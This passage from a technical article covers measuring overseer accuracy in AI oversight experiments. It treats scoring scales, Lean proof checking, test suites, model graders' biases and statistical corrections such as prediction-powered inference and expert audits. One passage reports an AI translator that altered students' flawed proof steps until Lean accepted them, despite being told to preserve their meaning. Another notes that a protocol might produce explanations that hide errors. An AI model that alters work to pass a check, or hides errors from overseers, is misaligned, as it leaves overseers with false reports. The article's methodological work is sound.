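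The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary too. Adding 5 to every quality and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every quality and difficulty and halving the discriminations. If an experimenter fits the model to two oversight protocols separately and sets the average quality to zero each time, both protocols score 0 even if one produces much better answers. To compare them, the experimenter needs to put the answers on a shared scale, either by fitting them all together with common criteria and graders or by anchoring. Sachdeva and Boudol anchored their scale by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings and estimating only the models' severities and thresholds.

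Even a well-anchored scale only ranks answers. If ten explanations of the bridge collapse all wrongly blame sabotage, one will still rank highest. To determine which answers are correct, the experimenter needs experts to accept or reject a sample of them, and can then set a cutoff at the point on the scale where experts are as likely to accept an answer as to reject it. The experts' errors carry over to the cutoff. If they accept long answers too readily, the cutoff will be wrong in the same way as the scale.

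### Answers that a single flaw makes wrong

For some tasks, answers fall into distinct classes, such as correct and incorrect. For example, a proof with one invalid step fails to prove its conclusion, however good the rest of it is.

A continuous scale can't easily show that a single invalid essential step makes a proof wrong. Suppose a proof has ten essential steps, and a grader checks each one. If the criteria all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a proof with eight valid steps gets an estimated quality of 0.70, one with nine gets 1.01 and one with ten gets 1.47. The proof with nine valid steps is wrong, but it would rank above 84% of answers. Nothing on the scale marks the difference between nine and ten valid steps as the one that matters, and strength elsewhere makes up for a fatal flaw, as it does in a weighted sum of rubric points.

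The model also assumes that better answers are more likely to satisfy each criterion. This may be false for criteria about errors. An ambitious explanation of the bridge collapse makes more claims than a cautious one, so it has more chances to include an error. Explanations that are better in other ways could therefore be less likely to satisfy a criterion such as "contains no false statement".

Classes don't require every wrong answer to be equally easy to recognise. Some flaws are obvious, while others escape most graders. A model can keep two classes as the truth and add a continuous trait within each, so that the chance of accepting a correct answer is Φ(*a* + *b*γ), where γ is a standard normal variable that differs from answer to answer but is the same for every grader. Here *a* and *b* describe the grader, and *b* sets how strongly the grader depends on the trait. The grader's overall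 sensitivity is

Φ(*a* / √(1 + *b*²))

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, a grader accepts a typical correct answer 93% of the time but accepts only 86% of all correct answers, because some are much harder to recognise.

Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, tested this model in simulations. It performed acceptably on data simulated from the model itself, but failed when some pairs of tests shared many more errors than others, and sometimes did worse than a model that assumes independence. Graders can easily produce that pattern, for example when two are versions of the same language model and the rest are people. A more flexible model that estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests within each class performed best overall.

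That flexibility is a problem when there are few graders. Three yes-or-no verdicts per answer leave no information for estimating correlations, so that information has to come from prior assumptions or gold labels. For a proof, the experimenter would then have experts determine which answers contain a fatal flaw, and use the continuous part of the model only to represent how easily graders miss it.

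## Scoring proofs, code and other work that a program can check

A computer can often give a yes-or-no answer to whether a proof is valid or a program meets its specification, so proofs and programs seem like the easiest open-ended answers to score. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic tasks for their debate study for this reason. But every automatic check compares the answer with something that a person or a model wrote, such as a formal statement, a set of tests or a reference file, and mistakes in that material lead to wrong scores.

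On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains what such code can establish. An experimenter has to check separately whether the formal proof passes Lean, whether the formal statement matches the question, and whether the human-readable proof has a gap.

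### The formal proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean's kernel does this checking, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. His team had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The false proof also got past an older version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug, which the checker's developer had already fixed.

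Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude models wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, but a false proof would pass only if several different programs accepted it.

The experimenter has to run the check and make sure that the code doesn't assume what it should prove. Running the check can require a powerful machine. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that its writer could not compile the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

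Failing to find a formal proof of a statement is much weaker evidence that it is false than finding one is that it is true. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements from published papers. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of them in Lean. An experimenter who counted every unproved statement as false would have rejected the other 10, a fifth of the dataset.

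### The formal statement

Xena gives an example of a false formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, and a correct proof of the real theorem would appear to fail.

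A statement that is too weak does more damage, because Lean will accept a proof of it. One of OpenAI's papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that all the code did. But an experimenter who marked every paper with Lean code as correct would have no formal evidence for the main result of about one in eight of those papers.

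Even experts misstate theorems. Mathematicians formalised and reviewed the 50 *Annals* statements by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. For another seven, they found that the original paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same source reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 fixes of this kind.

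Reviewers miss some of these mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which covers 227 textbook statements, most human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful. A review procedure that relied partly on a language model missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. *M2F* (2026) relies only on human audits to decide whether statements are faithful, because models that write statements and models that review them can make the same mistakes.

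Lean can expose some wrong formal statements. If a problem has exactly one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to statements that language models had translated. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were certainly wrong. Two model graders had judged 17 of the flagged statements faithful, and both changed their verdicts on all 17 when told about the second proof. The test can't detect a wrong statement that permits only one answer.

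Checking the definitions can also be a large job. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning doesn't help with simpler results, where a misstated theorem may well be true. When the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

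### The written proof

A correct formal proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean proof does establish the theorem, but they show that it doesn't correspond to the written proof.

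They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

In *LeanSide* (2026), the system translated students' proof steps into Lean less reliably when the steps were wrong. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) and 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). Lean often couldn't compile a flawed step as written, and the system revised its translation until it compiled, which repaired the student's error. It did this even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong. In other cases the step was vague and the translation made a stronger claim, so 19% isn't the rate at which errors would go undetected.

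The student added a false claim to Euclid's proof about primes, but a translator could leave that claim out and produce a valid formal proof. Someone still has to read what the student wrote to judge the student's argument.

### Marks and verdicts for written proofs

Mathematics competitions often mark proofs from 0 to 7. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 solutions by planting errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time, and their marks were within one point 85% of the time and within two points 94%. For competitions that only accept or reject a proof, the researchers cite agreement of about 90%.

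Part of that difference comes from the number of possible marks, so the difference doesn't prove that verdicts are more reliable. If only a 7 counts as valid, two graders who give 5 and 6 agree on the verdict, but two who give 6 and 7 disagree, although both pairs are one point apart. An experimenter who wants to estimate the share of proofs that are valid should therefore measure agreement on that verdict directly. Marks are more useful for finding out whether a protocol helps people write better incomplete proofs.

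The researchers measured agreement on marks with a version of Cohen's κ that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts scored 0.76, while language models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. Three of the four models in the main comparison gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, even when the researchers took the most common of 16 marks.

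Ospanov and colleagues reduced this generosity by having the model argue for each of the eight possible marks and then judge which argument was fairest. Kimi K2.5's average excess fell from 2.2 points to 0.2. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which an overseer judging new work usually lacks. The planted errors also depart from a known proof, so the study doesn't show how well the graders would judge an unfamiliar approach.

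*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of mathematics. Experts graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models for 272 university-level problems. They scored each proof on six levels from 0 to 1, with instructions to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allowed for minor gaps in the writing. The table compares three of the seven model graders with the experts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others using the formula for a grader's acceptance rate.

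| Grader | All proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but about 21% of its verdicts are wrong. It wrongly passes 13% of all the proofs and wrongly fails 8%, and these errors mostly cancel out in the pass rate. With the same error rates, it would pass 59% of a set in which 40% of the proofs were valid.

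The errors also depend on the subject. Some graders were much too generous in combinatorics, while in complex analysis several were harsher than the experts, who accepted routine steps without a full derivation. Asking for a pass or fail instead of a score did not remove the leniency.

Model graders can be stricter than human graders. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of grades for the quality of a solution. The model agreed with the graduates on 67% and with the undergraduates on 63%. Disagreements between the assistants often arose because one had missed an error. The model often found the same errors as the assistants but penalized them more heavily, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip. Better error detection wouldn't remove that disagreement, because the model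 applied a different standard.

Experts can also disagree substantially in their verdicts. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, two experts had a κ of 0.57 on one set of answers and 0.52 on another, and a model grader's κ with each of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The model grader gave GPT-5's proofs a score of 82%, and the experts gave them 81%. Gonzalez and colleagues had a third expert settle disagreements. This produces a single label, but the label doesn't show how often the first two experts differed.

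### Test suites as diagnostic tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. A test suite used this way is a diagnostic test for correctness. Its sensitivity is the share of correct programs that pass every test, and its specificity is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one.

Missing tests lower a test suite's specificity. A program that sorts customers by surname but crashes on an empty list will pass any suite without an empty-list test. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions that EvalPlus, which checked model-written code with 80 times as many tests, caught enough wrong programs that had previously passed to change the published ranking of the models.

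Over-specific tests lower the sensitivity. If the expected output lists Ana Silva before Bruno Silva, a correct program that leaves them in their original order fails, even though the task didn't specify an order for customers with the same surname. Most of the faulty BigCodeBench tasks that Elasky and colleagues found could likewise reasonably be read in more than one way. When many outputs are acceptable, a better test checks the required properties, which here are that the surnames are in order and that every customer appears exactly as often as in the input.

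Suppose, for illustration, that a suite has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and that a perfect overseer judges programs of which 70% are correct. The overseer's verdicts match the tests on

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.865

of the programs. Of the programs that fail the tests, 28% are correct ones that the overseer rightly accepts, so the overseer appears to let through more than a quarter of the faulty code.

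Rerunning the suite gives the same errors, because a test that accepts only one order for the Silvas will reject every program that uses the other. The errors can also favour one protocol. If an AI assistant tends to interpret ambiguous tasks as the test writer did, overseers who use it will write more programs that pass the tests without writing more correct ones.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unfit to use. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes to merge into a software project, may reject a working sorting routine because it is unreadable, duplicates an existing function or will be hard to modify later. If the tests define the right answer, an overseer who rejects that routine is marked wrong despite agreeing with the maintainer. Maintainers also disagree with one another, and they reject some good work by people. An experimenter who treats their decisions as the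 truth should mix in unlabelled human-written changes to learn how often maintainers accept work that is known to be good.

### What running a program can establish

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike, so an experimenter who has a trusted program to compare against cannot rely on a general equivalence check in place of tests. Given any program P, we can write two new ones, where the first prints 0 and the second runs P, ignores whatever P does, and then prints 0. These two behave alike exactly when P stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

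The result rules out a universal method, but people can still prove that two particular programs match. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, used AI to translate the consistent kernel into another programming language, then proved that the translation follows the original checking algorithm. People can also test every input when there are few of them, but a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take 585 years.

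Most experimenters have to settle for a sample. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, it passes *n* independently drawn tests with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 5%. So 300 passes are good evidence that the program fails on less than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. But a program that fails on one input in a thousand would still pass all 300 tests 74% of the time. If the test generator only produces lists of between 1 and 1,000 customers, no number of tests will reveal the crash on an empty list. Random sampling estimates how often a program fails under one distribution of inputs, but a specification usually requires it never to fail.

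### Spreadsheets with an expert's copy

A program can compare a spreadsheet with an expert's version, but experts can build a correct spreadsheet in different ways. SpreadsheetBench v2, a collection of business tasks, compares submitted workbooks with a reference cell by cell. A workbook passes if every target cell matches and at least 99.8% of the cells that should stay the same are unchanged. The median task has 142 target cells and 6,374 others.

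Hasanbeig and colleagues compared this check with two kinds of rubric on 777 workbooks produced by three models. A language model wrote the simple rubrics from the task and the original workbook. The RubricCraft rubrics came from a process that also used the changes in the expert's workbook and tested each rubric on a model's attempt. The same model applied both kinds of rubric.

| | Cell comparison | Simple rubric | RubricCraft |
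|---|---|---|---|
| Passes workbooks with under 80% of target cells matching | 0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Fails workbooks with at least 95% matching | 42.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Fails workbooks that differ only in cells the task didn't ask to change | 100% | 8.1% | 2.7% |

One task asked for typed-in values to be replaced with formulas. A submission linked a cell to another cell that held the same value, 0.053, and the comparison counted the link as an unwanted change. RubricCraft's rubric accepted equivalent links and gave the workbook full marks.

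The 0% in the first row is true by definition, since the reference determines which workbooks are wrong. RubricCraft beats the simple rubric partly because its rubric writer saw the expert's changes. The references also contain mistakes. The researchers revised rubrics after comparing attempts by three different models, and AI reviewers who examined 19 of the revisions found the reference wrong on 11 of those tasks. The models' attempts had exposed a problem in these tasks, so the error rate across the benchmark is probably lower. The reviewers judged that 11 of the revisions made the rubric better and four made it worse. Some revisions accepted a mistake that all three models had made, which is also a risk when grouping answers, because wrong answers can coincide.

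Grading accuracy also depends on what the grader can see. When the workbooks contained formulas without their computed values, 43% to 52% of one model's wrong workbooks passed under the RubricCraft rubrics. With the values filled in, 30% to 35% passed.

### Survival under critique

Sometimes there is no reference answer, no test suite and no expert who can judge the whole answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as correct if critics with a limited budget fail to establish an error in it. A critic has to identify something that a judge can check without understanding the rest of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a wrong step in the algebra.

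One model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may object to either, and a single successful objection removes the question. Another model then answers the question, and the question's author accepts or objects to that answer. The answer loses if a panel of uninvolved models unanimously upholds the objection. If the panel is split, humans decide.

The researchers turn the results into rankings with a model much like those for continuous scales:

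chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's average. With β = 1, α = 0 and δ = 0.5, the answer survives 62% of the time. In a mathematics trial with eight models, the rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated with results on ordinary benchmarks. They also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

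Surviving criticism is a weaker standard than correctness, as Marro and colleagues say, and the survival rate depends on the critics. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, that judges never uphold a false objection, and that critics expose 80% of the wrong answers. Then 76% of answers survive. If critics expose only half of the wrong answers, 85% survive, even though the answers are no better. Since only the question's author attacks the final answer, α also mixes skill at writing hard questions with skill at noticing errors. A correct answer can lose if it omits too many steps for the judges to follow, and a question is dropped if its author can't answer it, which probably removes many of the hardest ones.

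An oversight experiment that uses this score should keep the critics, judges and budget the same for every protocol. It could also plant known errors in some answers, as Ospanov and colleagues did with proofs, to estimate the share *h* of wrong answers that critics expose. If judges uphold no false objections, Rogan and Gladen's formula becomes

accuracy = (share surviving − (1 − *h*)) / *h*

With *h* = 0.80 and 76% surviving, this gives 70%, which is correct. If the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones and we therefore estimate *h* as 0.90, it gives 73%.

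## Correcting the score and testing the correction

Every substitute produces a raw score, such as the share of answers that a matcher accepted or the average points under a rubric. The experimenter turns this score into an estimate of the overseers' accuracy by drawing a calibration set, using it to estimate the grader's errors, correcting the score and adding an uncertainty interval. Comparing two oversight protocols is harder than scoring one, because the grader may make more mistakes on one protocol's answers than on the other's.

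### Drawing the calibration set

The best calibration set is a random sample of the answers under study, with every protocol represented. Experts label each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which protocol produced the answer. The experimenter uses these labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then puts both estimates into Rogan and Gladen's formula.

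Having experts label equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers distorts the matcher's estimated error rates. Suppose that overseers are right 70% of the time, and that the matcher has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.03. If experts label 100 answers of each kind, about 99 of the accepted answers and 19 of the rejected ones will be correct. The matcher will then seem to have accepted 99 of 118 correct answers, a sensitivity of 0.84 instead of 0.90. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the distortion.

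### The interval

The corrected score is uncertain because the experiment has a limited number of answers and because the calibration set has a limited number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes both. Let *a* be the corrected accuracy and *q* the raw score on *n* answers. Let *s* and *t* be the grader's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers, and let *J* = *s* + *t* − 1 as before. Then

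variance of *a* = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *a*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. The paper also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves the interval for small samples, and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, these intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

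If the matcher above scores 500 answers and its error rates are estimated from a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected accuracy is 70%, give or take 6.9 points. An experimenter who treated the error rates as exactly known would report a margin of 4.8 points.

The experimenter can narrow the interval without buying more labels by dividing them better. If both error rates are small, the best division is roughly

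*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*q* − 1) × √[(1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*)]

In the example, this ratio is 0.31, or about 153 correct answers and 47 incorrect ones, which reduces the margin to 6.4 points. The error rates in the formula come from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. The experimenter can't control the split precisely, because nobody knows whether an answer is correct until an expert labels it. The experimenter can plant errors in correct answers to get as many incorrect ones as needed, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

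In an example with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70, a raw score of 0.30 and unlimited graded answers, the paper estimates that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labels. Its own formula gives a width of 0.13 for 100 labels of each kind and 0.096 for 200 of each kind, so it is safer to read the figure as 200 per kind. The example is also favourable. False acceptances alone would produce a raw score of 0.30, so the corrected accuracy is about zero, and the interval loses its lower half because accuracy can't be negative. With a raw score of 0.70, which corrects to 0.67, the same formula requires about 540 labels in total.

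### Graders close to chance

Because of the division by *J*², a weak grader makes the corrected score much less precise. If *J* is 0.2, a five-point difference in accuracy changes the raw score by only one point. The correction multiplies both that one point and the random error by five.

At some point the experimenter would do better to ignore the grader and average the experts' labels. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are equal, and that the grader can score unlimited answers for free. The corrected score then has the smaller variance only if

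*a*(1 − *a*) > *s*(1 − *s*)/*J*²

This holds for accuracies between 17% and 83% when both rates are 0.90, but never when both are 0.85. The researchers tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot replies people preferred. None was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

### Prediction-powered inference

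Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity, so it also works for numerical scores. It takes the grader's average over all the answers and adds the average of expert score minus grader score in the calibration set. If the grader's average rubric score is 0.62 over all the answers, and in the calibration set the experts average 0.55 and the grader 0.60, the corrected average is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57.

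A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled answers − grader's average on the labelled ones)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' average alone. The procedure picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ approaches 0 as the grader approaches chance, so a useless grader adds almost no noise.

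*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when calibration answers are chosen at random, even the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ achieves the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to 200 randomly chosen answers with expert labels and 500 others with only grader verdicts, where the true accuracy is 70%.

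| Method | 95% margin, sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 | 95% margin, both 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.5 | ±40 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | ±5.7 | ±9.5 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±4.5 | ±6.3 |

Real graders can be as weak as those in the last column. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbots' replies people had preferred, and *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the data labelled by people (40 to 50 labels), Rogan and Gladen's formula gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which rule out almost nothing. PPI++ gave widths of 0.27 to 0.30, but a plain average of the human labels would have given about 0.25, so using the judges did not narrow the interval.

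Rogan and Gladen's formula is more accurate when the calibration set and the experiment have different shares of correct answers. Suppose the experimenter deliberately made half the calibration answers wrong, while 70% of the experiment's answers are correct. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, so Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 0.70. But the average difference between expert and grader depends on the share of correct answers. It is 0.035 in the calibration set and 0.061 in the experiment, so the basic prediction-powered estimate is 0.639 + 0.035 = 0.674 instead of 0.70. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when experts label a random sample of the answers under study, and Rogan and Gladen's formula is better when the labels come from a set built for the purpose.

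When scores are grades or continuous values, the grader's scores and the experts' may not be linearly related, because grades can be unevenly spaced. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the experts' average score separately for each grade, using those averages as predictions for the unlabelled answers, and then correcting for the remaining error. In their simulations, all the corrected intervals were valid even when the relation was far from linear, but those that allowed for a curve were narrowest.

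When labels are very scarce, an experimenter can accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy and both of the grader's error rates together, but confines the error rates to ranges derived from the labelled answers. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version with separate error rates for different levels of grader confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. The result is biased if the ranges exclude the true error rates.

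### Comparing two protocols

Suppose protocol B makes overseers more accurate than protocol A but also leads them to write longer explanations, which the matcher recognises less reliably. An experimenter pools the calibration answers from both protocols, finds a sensitivity of 0.85, and uses it for both.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Matcher's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
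| Matcher's false acceptance rate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Raw score | 0.639 | 0.608 |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| Corrected with each protocol's own sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The worse protocol ranks first under both the raw scores and the pooled corrections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that a shared correction divides the difference between the raw scores by *J*. If the grader is better than chance, the correction can therefore enlarge the difference but not reverse it.

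Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the size of the error when error rates from one set of answers are carried over to another. If *s*₀, *t*₀ and *J*₀ come from the calibration set, and *s* and *t* are the true rates for the protocol under study, then with a large sample

bias = [*a*(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − *a*)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / *J*₀

The bias is 0.70 × 0.05 / 0.82 = +0.043 for protocol A and 0.75 × (−0.05) / 0.82 = −0.046 for protocol B. The order reverses whenever the difference in bias favors the less accurate protocol and is larger than the difference in true accuracy. Here the biases differ by nearly nine points and the accuracies by five. More labels from the same pooled population don't reduce the bias, because the formula contains no sample size. Asking the grader several times and taking the majority verdict can make the bias larger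 or smaller.

*Bias and Uncertainty* shows such a reversal in real data. Two judges read the reasoning that two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had written for biology questions, without seeing the final answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw scores put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from Qwen's answers increased that lead to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model no longer confidently favored Qwen, but the interval ran from Qwen 64 points ahead to Gemma 53 points ahead, because the judge was close to chance on Gemma's answers. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

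The paper recommends reporting *J* for each system, along with the difference between the two values and an interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a calibration. Sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, where the models were within half a point of each other, the intervals for both judges included zero, but the shared corrections put Qwen 6 and 9 points ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie.

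Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents whose work differed in ways that affected the grader's accuracy. They gave the shared correction the exact average error rates, so any bias could come only from applying those averages to individual agents. The correction's largest bias was 24.5 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of real web agents, in which the sensitivity of three graders was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' records and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. They caution that length may not be the cause of this difference.

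### Random audits by experts

The remedy of Ameur and colleagues is to have experts label a random sample of each system's own answers, with known chances of selection. For every answer, a statistical model first predicts the chance *m* that it is correct, using the grader's verdict and features such as length, but never that answer's own expert label. A random draw then sends the answer to an expert with probability φ. An unaudited answer contributes *m* to the average, and an audited one contributes

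*m* + (expert's label − *m*) / φ

where the label is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Suppose that an answer is wrong, the model predicts 0.8, and φ is 0.12. The answer contributes 0.8 in 88% of draws and 0.8 − 0.8/0.12 = −5.87 in the other 12%, which averages out to 0, the correct value. The same cancellation occurs whatever the model predicts, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it. With φ the same for all answers and only the verdict as a predictor, this is close to PPI++.

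In the simulation with four agents, the bias of the audited estimates stayed below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. The researchers also tried estimating separate error rates for each kind of answer instead. With 48 kinds and 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the answers belonged to a kind with enough labels, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 8 points. Auditing a random 12% of the answers gave an average error of about 2 points.

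The experimenter can audit uncertain answers more often than obvious ones, but the gain may be small. In one simulation, auditing every answer at the same rate gave a variance only 8% above that of the ideal allocation. It matters more to avoid stopping early, because an ordinary 95% interval loses its 95% coverage if the experimenter recalculates it after every answer and stops as soon as it looks decisive. Over 3,000 answers, such intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of simulated runs. Ameur and colleagues describe a wider interval that allows continual checking and contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs. The experimenter can instead fix the number of audits in advance, which is simpler.

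Answers that share a question or an overseer aren't independent, and the interval has to account for that. In another simulation, eight equally good systems worked on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 19% of runs, and grouping them by project reduced this to 3.5%. If two protocols use the same questions, the experimenter should also keep each question's two results paired when calculating the uncertainty of the difference.

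### Gold labels with errors of their own

An audit estimates how often the auditors would call an answer correct. If they compare each answer with the reference, they will mark correct answers wrong when the reference omits them. In the earlier example of questions with several correct answers, even a perfectly random audit done this way would score the overseers at 50.4% instead of 70%.

A rubric that omits something important causes the opposite error. If it misses a fifth of the wrong answers, even experts who apply it flawlessly will score the same overseers at 76%. Auditing more answers this way only narrows the interval around the wrong figure, so the auditors should judge answers without the reference or the rubric.

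Auditors may still make mistakes. A protocol could even mislead both auditors and overseers, for instance by producing explanations that hide its errors well, and would then look better than it is. Having more experts independently label some of the audited answers shows how much the auditors disagree, but not which errors they share. The experimenter should also count missing labels. If auditors skip the longest answers, the labeled answers are no longer a random sample.

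### Why a good fit is weak evidence

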